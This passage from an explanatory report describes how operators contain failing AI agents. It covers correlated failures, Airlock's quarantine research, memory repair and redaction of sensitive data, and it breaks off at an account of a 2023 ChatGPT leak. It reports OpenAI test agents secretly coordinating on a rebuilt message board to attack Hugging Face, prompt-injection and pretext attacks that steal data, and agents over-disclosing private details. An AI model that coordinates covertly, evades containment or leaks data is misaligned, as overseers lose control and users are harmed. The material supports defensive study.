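The limit of 200 was sensible, but the module responded badly when a file exceeded it. If the module had kept using the last good file, customers would at worst have had slightly outdated bot detection.

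Machines on the older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors. Having two versions did not prevent the failure, since both read the same file.

The cause was hard to find. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files, so at first the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, although Cloudflare later said the outage lasted two hours and ten minutes.

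Cloudflare has data centres in hundreds of cities, so a fire in one would have done little harm to the others. But they all received the same configuration almost at once. On 5 December 2025, another configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small", with three main parts. First, engineers would release configuration changes in stages, as they already did with new software, starting with employees and then a growing share of customers. The system would automatically restore the old version if something looked wrong. Second, engineers would assume that every connection between services could fail and define a safe default for each. Third, they would remove circular dependencies, such as the dashboard login that relied on a failing service, and make emergency access faster.

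Attackers change tactics quickly, so staging updates to bot detection leaves websites exposed for longer. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful but rarely necessary. If a bot module fails, Cloudflare prefers to let traffic through by default, which suits a news site better than a shop that depends on bot detection to stop fraud.

In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete. Staged releases should catch any file that crashes a machine on arrival, but they are less likely to catch a fault that appears only after the last stage, such as a slow loss of accuracy.

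### Separate sandboxes, shared dependencies

Agents can share a weakness, as Cloudflare's data centres did. Suppose the shop runs three copies of its refund agent, one for each country it sells to, each in a separate sandbox. Harmful code in one sandbox cannot reach the other two, but all three copies call the same model, take their tokens from the same credential store and load the same instructions. An outage at the model's provider stops all of them. A thief who gets into the credential store can act as any of them. If an employee mistypes a £50 refund limit as £500 in the shared instructions, all three start offering larger refunds.

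Engineers call these correlated failures, and even a small shared cause can dominate the risk. Let p be the probability that a given copy fails on a given day, and β the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause and hit every copy. The probability that all n copies fail on the same day is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If three copies each fail on 1% of days and fail independently, all three fail together on one day in a million. If a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause all three share, they fail together on about one day in 1,000. Running ten copies instead of three, or strengthening the sandboxes, would barely change that, because neither reduces the failures from shared causes.

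Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which are harder to notice than an outage. A message that persuades one copy to issue an improper refund will probably work on the others. The IsolateGPT experiments hint at this. In the ordinary assistant, attacks that tried to steal data through two apps got past the first app about 42% of the time, and about 81% of those also got past the second. Wu, Roesner and colleagues suggest that a prompt that has fooled a model once can fool it again, or that models become easier to fool as their context grows. Both apps shared one context, so the result doesn't show how often separate copies would fail together. IsolateGPT's spokes have separate contexts, but in the tests they all ran on GPT-4.

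An operator can find shared dependencies by listing everything each agent needs to run and everything staff need to stop or repair it. Cloudflare's login problem concerned an item on the second list. The shop would have a similar problem if staff and agents relied on the same credential store, and staff had to log in through it to reach the agents' off switch. If the credential store went down, agents that already held valid tokens could keep issuing refunds while staff were locked out.

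Some shared dependencies are easy to split. The shop can try new instructions on one copy for a day before giving them to the others, and it can issue each country's copy a token that works only for that country's orders. Adding a second model takes more work, because staff have to write and test every instruction twice. Two models with similar training may also still make some of the same mistakes. A backup model also needs a quota large enough for all the work that falls back on it, which the backup in Wu's personal assistant lacked.

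## Quarantining a component after its output has spread

Sandboxes and narrow tokens limit what each agent can do, but agents that work together still have to read each other's output. Suppose the shop adds an agent that summarises supplier notices, and it shortens "refund faulty kettles in full" to "refund kettles in full". By the time an employee notices, the refund agent has read the summary and saved the rule in its notes. Stopping the summarising agent prevents more bad summaries, but the refund agent keeps refunding kettles that aren't faulty, and neither its sandbox nor its token blocks the payments because it is allowed to make them.

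Staff could also quarantine the refund agent. To quarantine a running component is to isolate it after it, or something it has read, turns out to be faulty. It is hard to decide how far to extend the quarantine, because stopping too few agents leaves the bad rule in place, while stopping all of them loses work that had nothing to do with kettles. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses what to stop from a record of which agent read what.

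### Permissions and a record of reads

Airlock's agents form a tree in which a parent agent hands tasks to child agents. A child's permissions can only be the same as its parent's or narrower:

Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p)

Here p is the parent's task, c is the child's task, and Scope is the set of actions a task may take. Grant(agent(c)) is the set of actions that administrators allow the agent running c. The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions in both sets, and ⊆ means the child may receive fewer than these but no others. If a parent that may read orders and issue refunds passes a task to an agent that may read orders and send email, the child can at most read orders.

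Narrow permissions don't stop a bad rule from spreading, but they limit what a contaminated task could do next. Airlock needs a complete record to trace the spread. Its agents hold no device credentials. A program on each machine carries their messages, reads and device commands, and logs them in order. A central controller combines the logs into a provenance graph, which has an arrow from each output to every task that read it. The graph also has an arrow from each turn of a conversation to the next, because the agent's memory carries over.

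When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller follows the arrows forward using this rule:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or some u → v exists with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here, u and v are outputs or tasks in the graph, and taint(v) means that v is contaminated. X₀ is the set of items listed as faulty in the alert. The arrow u → v means that v used u, t_taint(u) is when u became contaminated, and t_use(u → v) is when v used it. So an item is contaminated if it is listed as faulty in the alert, or if it used something that was already contaminated.

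The time condition excludes work that used an agent's output before the agent was contaminated. If the refund agent took in the bad rule at 10:05, a report that used its notes at 10:00 is clean and one that used them at 10:10 is not. Airlock can still mark too much as contaminated, because it assumes that a task used everything it received unless the task declares which inputs it used. An agent that ignored the bad summary can therefore count as contaminated too.

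### Full quarantine and the cheaper cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. The controller pauses every contaminated task, withdraws its ability to send anything out, and holds its outputs and pending actions. This needs no calculation beyond the tracing, but it stops a contaminated agent's harmless work too.

The other response, the optimised cut, looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that still keeps contaminated tasks away from protected actions. Operators decide which actions to protect. The controller solves this problem:

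minimise Σ c(a) over all a in C, where C ⊆ A,

so that s cannot reach t in G after removing R̂(a) for every a in C.

G is a map of the work in progress, including the next steps each task's permissions would allow. In G, s stands for the contaminated tasks and t for the protected actions. A is the set of available switches, such as pausing a task or withdrawing one permission, and C is the set the controller chooses. c(a) estimates how much healthy work switch a would stop, and R̂(a) is the set of connections switch a can break in time.

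For example, suppose a contaminated assistant can answer questions and switch a lamp, and only the lamp is protected. If pausing the assistant carries a penalty of 6 and withdrawing its permission to switch the lamp carries a penalty of 1, the controller withdraws the permission and the assistant keeps answering questions. If the assistant controlled seven protected devices, each with a penalty of 1, pausing it would carry the lower total penalty.

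A switch counts only if it can take effect before the harm does:

R̂(a) = {e ∈ R(a) : t_now + β + L(σ(a)) < d(e)}

R(a) is the set of all connections that the switch would break given unlimited time, and e is one of them. The current time is t_now, β is the time allowed for planning, σ(a) is the machine where the switch acts, and L(σ(a)) is the delay in controlling that machine. The deadline d(e) is the earliest time an action could pass through e.

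Zhan and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for control, so a switch takes effect after 450 milliseconds. That is soon enough to stop a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but not one due in 300 milliseconds. Stopping the second command would require a machine with a control delay below 250 milliseconds.

The 400-millisecond estimate was sometimes wrong. Control commands to the busiest machine took up to 2,299 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. With that delay, the controller would count a command due in one second as stoppable, but the lamp would switch before the restriction arrived. Airlock therefore adds temporary holds on whatever the contaminated tasks try to send, and wider holds if a deadline is close. It lifts them only after every machine involved has confirmed its restrictions and the central log has caught up. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions,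 no contaminated task can carry out a protected action after that point, which came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert in their main tests. The proof doesn't cover actions before then.

### The smart-home experiments

Zhan and colleagues tested the system on a smart-home service. A planning agent writes a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, handles requests, one every two seconds on average, and switches a desk lamp in 30% of them. A separate automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

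The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks were typically contaminated and 7 wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds later. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on contaminated memory | Healthy automation commands |
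|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source had no effect because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which was not at fault.

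Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, because the contamination had stayed inside the team. In 54 runs of other workflows, where contamination often crossed between teams, stopping the team prevented all contaminated protected actions in only 15 runs, while both versions of Airlock did so in all 54.

The optimised cut let through nearly as many contaminated answers as taking no action. The researchers had left answers unprotected, so the cut was not designed to block them. That may be acceptable for small talk about a lamp, but not for an assistant that tells customers what they are owed. Protecting the answers as well removes most of the cut's advantage in this example, because the assistant then has to stop answering.

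When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source was the simplest response and the best, keeping all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock averaged 9 correct answers, because their hold arrived before the first read in only one run out of five.

A second experiment used language models and real lamps. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar containing a false booking, and in every faulty run the model that read the booking treated it as real. Without containment, the five setups that each used a single model issued 135 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alert, but with either version of Airlock there were none. When the false booking reached the top planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

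### Wider results and assumptions

Existing frameworks for running several agents offer less selective controls. With Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling the faulty agent contained 12 of 42 faults. Cancelling every agent contained all 42 but preserved none of the work at risk. The LangGraph framework can return a whole workflow to an earlier checkpoint. This contained all 18 faults in its test but preserved a median of only 16% of the work without redoing it. The reruns also repeated 25 external actions, which is harmless for an action like switching on a lamp but costs money for one like issuing a refund.

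In the same comparison, full quarantine kept a median of 83% of the work at risk and the optimised cut kept 100%. However, over 48 matched runs the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−1.8 to 10.6). A simpler version that held contaminated outputs and pending actions without pausing any task also contained all 54 faults, and kept a median of 94%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from tracing the reads. The cut was clearly better only when contaminated tasks continued to create new tasks. In ten such runs, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

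These results depend on three assumptions. First, something other than Airlock has to raise the alert and identify the true source. When the researchers identified only a later symptom in the alert, and Airlock started tracing from there, it contained 27 of 36 runs. The other 9 all came from a workflow in which the source had also fed other branches. Second, every message and action has to pass through the logging program, because Airlock can't trace a read that wasn't logged. Third, the faulty agents must not try to evade the system.

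The prototype also works only at a small scale. On a workflow with 63 agents, the central log fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was contained. Airlock still marked the uncontained runs as undetermined and kept its holds in place.

### A message board that came back

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but since May some had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. The attempt to contain this is described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in OpenAI's technical report:

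- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test that was using the service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also wiped the messages.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed.
- On 8 July, agents created a new message board on the rebuilt service.
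- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, confirm in the full report that agents used the board to coordinate the attack.

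Wiping the board removed the messages but not whatever had led agents to create it. The agents that rebuilt it ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to this model. The tendency may therefore have persisted in the model's weights, which wiping a server does not change. Agents stuck on hard tasks may also have found the shared service again and used it the same way. It is unclear from the reports which explanation matters more, but in both cases new agents could restart the exchange without any of the old messages.

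The response also suffered because the people running it did not know what they had to contain. Another team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not see its significance. Airlock would probably not have provided this information, since it assumes agents use only the channels it records.

### Cleaning memory before an agent returns

Airlock stops contaminated actions but does not repair memory. In the smart home, none of the responses to the late alert led to a correct answer, because the bad schedule was already in the assistant's memory. Few researchers have worked on this kind of repair. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works (about 6%) on agents' memory and other lasting state. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census.

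Deleting the original error is not enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a targeted repair, which for the refund agent would work as follows:

1. Delete the note that says to refund all kettles.
2. Trace every conclusion, plan and later note that used it.
3. Keep those that also rest on a clean source. For example, the agent's conclusion that order 4417 was for a kettle stands if the order record confirms it.
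4. Set the others aside, and rerun only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

The third step is lenient. If a plan sets both a destination and a budget, one clean source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

Wang and colleagues tested several repairs on 150 constructed cases, telling each method which memories were faulty. They then repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the error returned. With targeted repair, 85.3% of answers were correct at first, but 26.6% of those failed on the repeat, so the share of lasting repairs was 0.853 × (1 − 0.266), or about 63%. The same calculation for the other methods changes their ranking:

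| Repair | Correct at first | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 41% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Targeted repair | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
| A language model decides what to redo | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Targeted deletion, then rerun every step | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

Targeted repair is the best choice for correcting one answer with few model calls. For an agent that is about to return to work, rerunning every step seems worth the extra calls. Erasing everything worked badly because it also removed true facts the agent needed. The figures come from single runs with GPT-4o, an older model, and leave out the hardest step, finding the faulty memory.

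Searching for suspicious text is a poor way to find a component's bad output once it has spread. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory and scored each clean-up from 0 to 1. Filters that look for hidden instructions and leaked secrets scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, which scored 0. A false entry such as "Refund kettles in full" would pass such a filter because it looks like any other shop rule. Records of where each entry came from helped recovery most in that test, though the researchers had designed both the test and the record format.

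An agent's memory also has to match its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together before each decision, so that both can be restored to the same point. In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. Restarting the task would have recovered the files but lost the repairs. The agent instead returned to the point before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and finished the task.

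Across 82 engineering tasks, agents that could rewind both their context and their files succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 62.2% for agents that could only continue. Restoring the context but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, which is worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent was working from a memory of files that had since changed. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, only slightly better than continuing.

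In AgentRewind, the agent also writes a note about what went wrong before it rewinds, and receives that note afterward. This helps after an ordinary mistake but is risky after contamination, because under Airlock's rule a note written by a contaminated agent is itself contaminated. Staff or a clean agent should write the note instead.

Some things should not go back to their earlier state at all. Ding and colleagues warn that a rollback can repeat a payment or revive a permission that somebody has since revoked. For the refund agent, the work before its return might look like this:

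| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| The false kettle rule | Delete it from working memory and keep a copy for investigators |
| Notes and summaries based on the rule | Delete them unless a clean source supports all of their content |
| The agent's context and working files | Restore both to the same moment, before the agent first read the rule |
| Permissions | Load the current ones, not the saved ones |
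| Refunds already paid | Keep the record, so that a rerun does not pay them again |
| Copies that other agents have read | Trace and repair them too |

The last row may never be complete. Jing and colleagues note that rollback becomes much harder once agents share memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a recovery list what they repaired, what they tested and what they could not reach. Before restoring the refund agent, the shop should also test a fresh copy by loading the repaired memory and asking it to refund a working kettle, with the refund tool in preview mode.

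## Removing sensitive fields so that a failure reveals less

If the refund agent emails one customer's card number to another, quarantining the agent afterwards can't undo the leak. The shop can rule out that leak by never giving the agent the number. Removing sensitive fields in this way limits what a later failure can reveal, whatever causes it.

### Four ways to remove a field

The table applies a different method to each of four fields in one customer's record.

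| Method | Stored value | What the agent receives | What still works | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Staff note: "Back surgery in May, leave parcels inside the porch" | Nothing | Refunds and questions about orders | Following the delivery request |
| Masking | Card 4929 0000 1234 8820 | Card ending 8820 | Telling the customer which card will receive the refund | Charging the card |
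| Reversible token | Maryam Shah | CUSTOMER_17 | Writing an email, because the loop program puts the name back before sending | Noticing that a message is signed with someone else's name |
| Coarsening | 14 Mill Lane, Leeds | Leeds | Estimating a delivery date | Printing an address label |

A refund works under all four methods, because the refund tool needs only an order number and an amount.

The loop program has to keep a list that links each token to a name. Anyone who obtains the list can reverse the tokens, so access to it must require separate credentials that the agent doesn't have. Using the same token for a person every time lets the agent see that two orders came from that person, but it also lets a thief see this.

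*SurrogateShield* (2026) proposes realistic stand-ins instead of placeholders, so "Maryam Shah" might become another plausible name. This keeps the text natural for the model. But if the program fails to swap the real name back, the customer receives an email addressed to somebody else, and staff may not notice the mistake, whereas "Dear CUSTOMER_17" is obviously wrong.

Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used redaction tool, can also replace a value with a hash, a fingerprint computed from it. Hashing protects short numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every possibility and look for a match. Suppose a stolen log contains the plain hash of a 16-digit card number along with its first six and last four digits. The six missing digits allow a million combinations, but card numbers include a check digit that rules out nine in ten of them, leaving only 100,000 to try. Mixing a key into the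 hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

### Listing what may pass, or searching for what may not

To remove sensitive fields, a program can either pass only the fields on a list, such as order number, item, price and date, or pass everything except what a detector flags as sensitive.

If the shop starts storing dates of birth, a list of allowed fields keeps them from the agent until someone adds that field, whereas a detector lets them through unless it can already recognise them. Mistakes in a list are also easier to find. When the list omits a field the agent needs, the agent fails at its task and somebody complains, but nobody complains about a field that a detector misses until it leaks.

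Lists work only for data that is already divided into fields. The staff's free-text notes are a single field, but one sentence in them can contain a delivery instruction, a diagnosis and a neighbour's phone number. The shop must either drop the notes or search them for sensitive details.

### How much detectors miss

If a detector finds each sensitive item with probability r, and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least one of the n items in a document is

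1 − rⁿ.

A detector that finds 99% of sensitive items will miss at least one in 63% of documents that contain 100 of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A detector that finds 99.9% will still miss at least one in about 10% of such documents, and reducing that to 1% requires finding 99.99%. The risk is much lower for short texts. In a note with three sensitive items, the 99% detector misses something only 3% of the time.

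In practice, a detector's misses are correlated. One that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it on every page. For a given average accuracy, more documents are therefore fully redacted than if misses were independent, but the rest reveal the same person's name repeatedly.

How accurately a filter detects personal data depends heavily on the type of data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested Presidio on two datasets. Presidio found every email address with no false positives, and did almost as well on phone numbers. It found at most 62% of locations. Even at that rate, it would miss at least one of three locations 76% of the time if its misses were independent. It found all the dates, but only 13% of what it masked as a date was personal data. It would mask the purchase dates that a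 refund agent needs to apply a 30-day returns policy.

Language models recognise more, but they are far from 99%. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic records in 25 languages, scores detectors with F1, which falls when a detector misses items or flags harmless text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.636 out of 1, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 0.597. Rule-based detectors did worst on the most sensitive items and on information that a text only implies. Stronger models have since appeared, and nobody has checked how well scores on these synthetic records predict scores on real ones.

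*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, most of them based on real ones. Its score measures how much of the clearly sensitive material a model removes, with deductions for careless or unnecessary removals. The best language models, equipped with tools, averaged 0.71. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released for this purpose, scored 0.58. The researchers work for A10 Networks, a network-security company.

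On 48 of the documents, the best models scored 0.81 and human participants scored 0.77. The 85 participants agreed with the researchers' labels on 89.4% of the items that anyone should remove and 94.1% of the safe text, but on only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. A detector cannot reach 99% on such context-dependent items because people don't agree on the right answer.

A shop choosing a detector should therefore test it on the shop's own notes, and count both the harmless words it removes and the sensitive ones it misses. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures how many business terms survive redaction as well as how much personal data the redactor finds.

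### Where removal can happen

Customer data passes through several places in the refund agent's system, and each one can leak separately.

| Place | What the shop could do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Pass listed fields and drop or search the notes | The agent misses relevant details in the notes |
| Before a tool call | Trim each argument to what that tool needs | A tool may reject or misread the trimmed value |
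| Memory | Save tokens instead of names, and delete notes when an order closes | Customers have to repeat themselves |
| Logs and error messages | Record tokens and error codes | Staff need a second, protected source to investigate some faults |
| Replies during degraded operation | Give the order's status but no personal details | Some customers have to wait for a person |

Removing sensitive fields before the model sees them protects the most, because a field that never enters the model's context cannot appear in a later tool call, note or reply. The detector that finds these fields should run on the shop's own machines because, as *SurrogateShield* points out, cloud detection services receive the text they are supposed to protect.

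Logs need their own protection. A full customer record that reaches the agent also reaches the log, where more people can read it and it may stay for years. Error messages can contain data too, for example when a database error includes the rejected value. The shop shouldn't remove everything, though, since trimmed error messages hid the cause of a failure in Wu's personal assistant. An error code, a time and a customer token would let staff trace a fault without exposing the customer's name to everyone who reads the log.

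Removing sensitive fields before a tool call is difficult because the tool often needs part of a value. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The agent sends the weather service the cancer centre's full name and address, which suggests a diagnosis, although the city would have been enough. A filter that could only allow or block the call would either leak the diagnosis or leave the user without a forecast.

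Their program rewrites the argument instead. To decide what matters, it calculates a privacy cost:

PC = Σ S × E × N

The sum covers every sensitive item in the call. S is the item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, and E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The weather call contains a health item (4), a street address (3) and a postcode (3), so its sum is 10. Replacing all three items with "New York, NY" brings the sum to 0.

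Li and Xu gave three models, all from 2024, 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. On 307 live calls, a program that rewrites tool arguments cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, typically in under 2 milliseconds. All the rewritten arguments remained valid, but that doesn't guarantee that the tool returns what the user wanted. The program's default detector found only about 44% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Adding a language-analysis tool raised this to 74% but added 26 milliseconds.

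### Permanent removal and removal after a fault

The agent should never receive a field that it doesn't need. Withholding such a field does no harm even if the restriction proves needless (C = 0), so the threshold for restricting the agent, C / (C + L), falls to zero. None of the refund agent's tasks require a full card number, so the shop should remove it permanently.

Withholding names and addresses, however, makes the agent less useful. The shop could normally let the agent see them and remove them when something looks wrong, for example when a customer reports receiving another person's details. Without them, the agent could still tell people whether a refund had gone through, while staff handled changes of address.

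Removing fields after a fault doesn't affect what the agent has already read. If the agent's context contains 30 customers' addresses when the fault is detected, filtering the next record leaves all 30 in place. The loop program has to end the conversation, clear any notes the agent saved, and start a new conversation with redacted records. Removing the fields permanently avoids these steps and also limits what undetected faults can reveal.

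If the redactor itself fails, Li and Xu's program can block the call, which is the default, send the original data and log the incident, or send it with a flag asking the user to confirm. Blocking is right for sensitive data, but it stops the agent if every record has to pass through the redactor. A better fallback for the shop is to drop the free-text notes and pass only the listed fields, since copying those fields needs no detector. The loop program should make this switch rather than leave it to the agent, because agents have uploaded files after a scan failed.

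A redactor can also keep running but stop removing anything. The loop program can catch this by adding an invented card number to each text before redaction and checking that the number is gone afterwards. If the number is still there, the program treats the redactor as down.

### Agents that receive only what a task needs

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested both letting an agent decide what to disclose and having something else decide what the agent receives. They gave agents invented user profiles with 26 fields, such as allergies, religion and phone number, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An outside party then asked for one field at a time, sometimes with a false pretext, such as a claim that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

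AirGapAgent uses two models. The first receives the user's task and full profile, and selects the fields the task needs. It never receives the outside party's messages, so a pretext in them cannot influence the selection. The second model exchanges messages with the outside party but receives only the selected fields.

The table gives the results for Gemini Ultra on the clearer tasks and fields.

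| Agent | Pretext | Appropriate questions answered | Private fields protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with the full profile | No | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| One model with the full profile | Yes | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | No | 88.7% | 97.2% |
| AirGapAgent | Yes | 87.3% | 96.7% |

Without a pretext, the single model protected private fields almost as well as the separated design and was more useful. The separation was worth the lost usefulness only under attack, when it prevented most of the leaks. These models are now old, and newer ones may not be fooled by a pretext such as an alien invasion. The reason for the separation still holds, however, because an agent can't reveal a field it doesn't have, whatever pretext an attacker uses.

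The first model needs a precise task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as "recommendations", instead of the specific task of choosing a film for tonight, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without a pretext. Staff who write "help the customer" as the refund agent's task would give a minimiser very little basis for deciding which fields to remove.

Agents also leak when nobody is trying to trick them. Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, set 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email, that contained both the information the agent needed and private details it didn't. In one, the agent had to comment on a code change that colleagues had discussed in a chat, and its comment also mentioned one colleague's upcoming absence. The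 researchers tried three remedies on GPT-4o:

| Remedy | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.2% |
| A model removes private details first | 42.7% | 14.2% |
| A model checks the output | 41.5% | 14.6% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 41.5% | 8.5% |

Removing details first prevented about 60% of the leaks in this test, although Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe it as ineffective. It reduced the number of completed tasks slightly less than the instructions did, but the instructions prevented more leaks. Nobody was attacking the agent, so the test provides little evidence of how well either remedy would work against a pretext. The remedies work at different points, so an operator can combine them.

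The same study shows why operators shouldn't rely on a model's answers about privacy. GPT-4o's privacy score was 91.5% when the researchers asked it directly whether it was acceptable to share the private details, but it kept them private only 63.8% of the time when it carried out the tasks.

### When an agent fills the gap

Withholding a field can make an agent look for it elsewhere. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a summary that contained everything for a web form except one item. In one scenario, a user returning a product supplies its name, the purchase date and the reason, but the form also asks for something found only in the user's account pages, where the agent is still logged in. A person might leave the box empty or give up, but the agents often searched the account and copied other things they found there into the form's optional boxes. The form encouraged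 this by suggesting that extra details would speed things up.

The researchers tested three agent frameworks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Their over-disclosure score is the average of the share of unneeded categories of information that the agent submitted and the same share weighted by sensitivity. The mean score among successful submissions was 36%. The agents also revealed 39% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions.

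On job applications, three of the models instead invented the missing email address in every run, so they leaked nothing, but the applications failed. Whether agents make up a missing item seems to depend on whether they can guess it, and an email address follows a familiar pattern, unlike an order number. So an empty field is more dangerous for the refund agent than one marked "withheld: ask staff", which gives the agent an instruction to follow.

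Instructions to use only approved sources raised the share of runs that succeeded without any improper disclosure from 10% to 23%, but lowered overall success to 30%. Cheong and colleagues give two figures for overall success without the instructions, 41.1% and 52.8%, so the drop was either 11 or 23 percentage points.

Checking the form just before submission worked much better. A separate model compared each box with the user's summary and emptied any optional box whose contents didn't come from the summary. This reduced the over-disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2%. Task success stayed at 65%, and could hardly have fallen, since the checker never touched required boxes. This exemption is also the method's main weakness, because the website's operator decides which boxes are required. A dishonest operator could mark "names of everyone in your household" as required, and the checker would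 let the answer through. Li and Xu guard against a similar trick by flagging any tool whose description lists every field as necessary. The system should ask the user about required boxes that the summary can't fill.

The check also removes nothing from the agent's context, so anything the agent found could still leak later. Only an isolation boundary around the account pages would have kept the agent from reading them.

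### Identifying people from what remains

Removing names does not make a record anonymous, because the remaining details can identify one person. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of people in the United States. In 2006, Philippe Golle estimated 63%.

Free text contains many more clues than these three. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers and a redacted note reads "customer in Leeds, bought a kettle in March, recovering from back surgery". If 1% of customers live in Leeds and 0.5% of those bought a kettle in March, ten people remain, and probably only one has had back surgery recently. A detector that looks for names and numbers would find nothing to remove. Changing "Leeds" to "northern England" would help, but each clue has to become vaguer to keep the group of matching customers large.

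Language models make it easy to infer removed fields from the data that remains. Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Staab and others on how models can work out many personal attributes from ordinary writing. In the AirGapAgent experiments, Bagdasarian and colleagues noticed that an email address of the form firstname.lastname could reveal the removed name and suggest the user's gender and ethnicity. Under attack, the agent answered 61% of the questions about gender that it should have refused, although the first model had withheld that field 73% of the time. These answers weren't necessarily right, because the test counted any answer as a failure to protect the field. The agent also answered 70% of such questions about pets, a field the first model always withheld.

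Redacted data therefore still needs access controls and a deletion date. Participants in the *RedactionBench* study disagreed most about details whose sensitivity depends on context, which are often the ones that identify someone. A shop that wants to publish its agent's logs, or share them with a supplier, should not rely on a detector to make them safe.

### Two leaks at OpenAI

Two incidents at OpenAI, as described in the company's own notices, show how much the damage from a leak depends on decisions made before it.

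On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw other people's data. According to OpenAI, its servers shared a pool of connections to a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and went to whoever used that connection next. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, it looked like a valid answer. A change to the server that morning caused a surge of cancelled requests.

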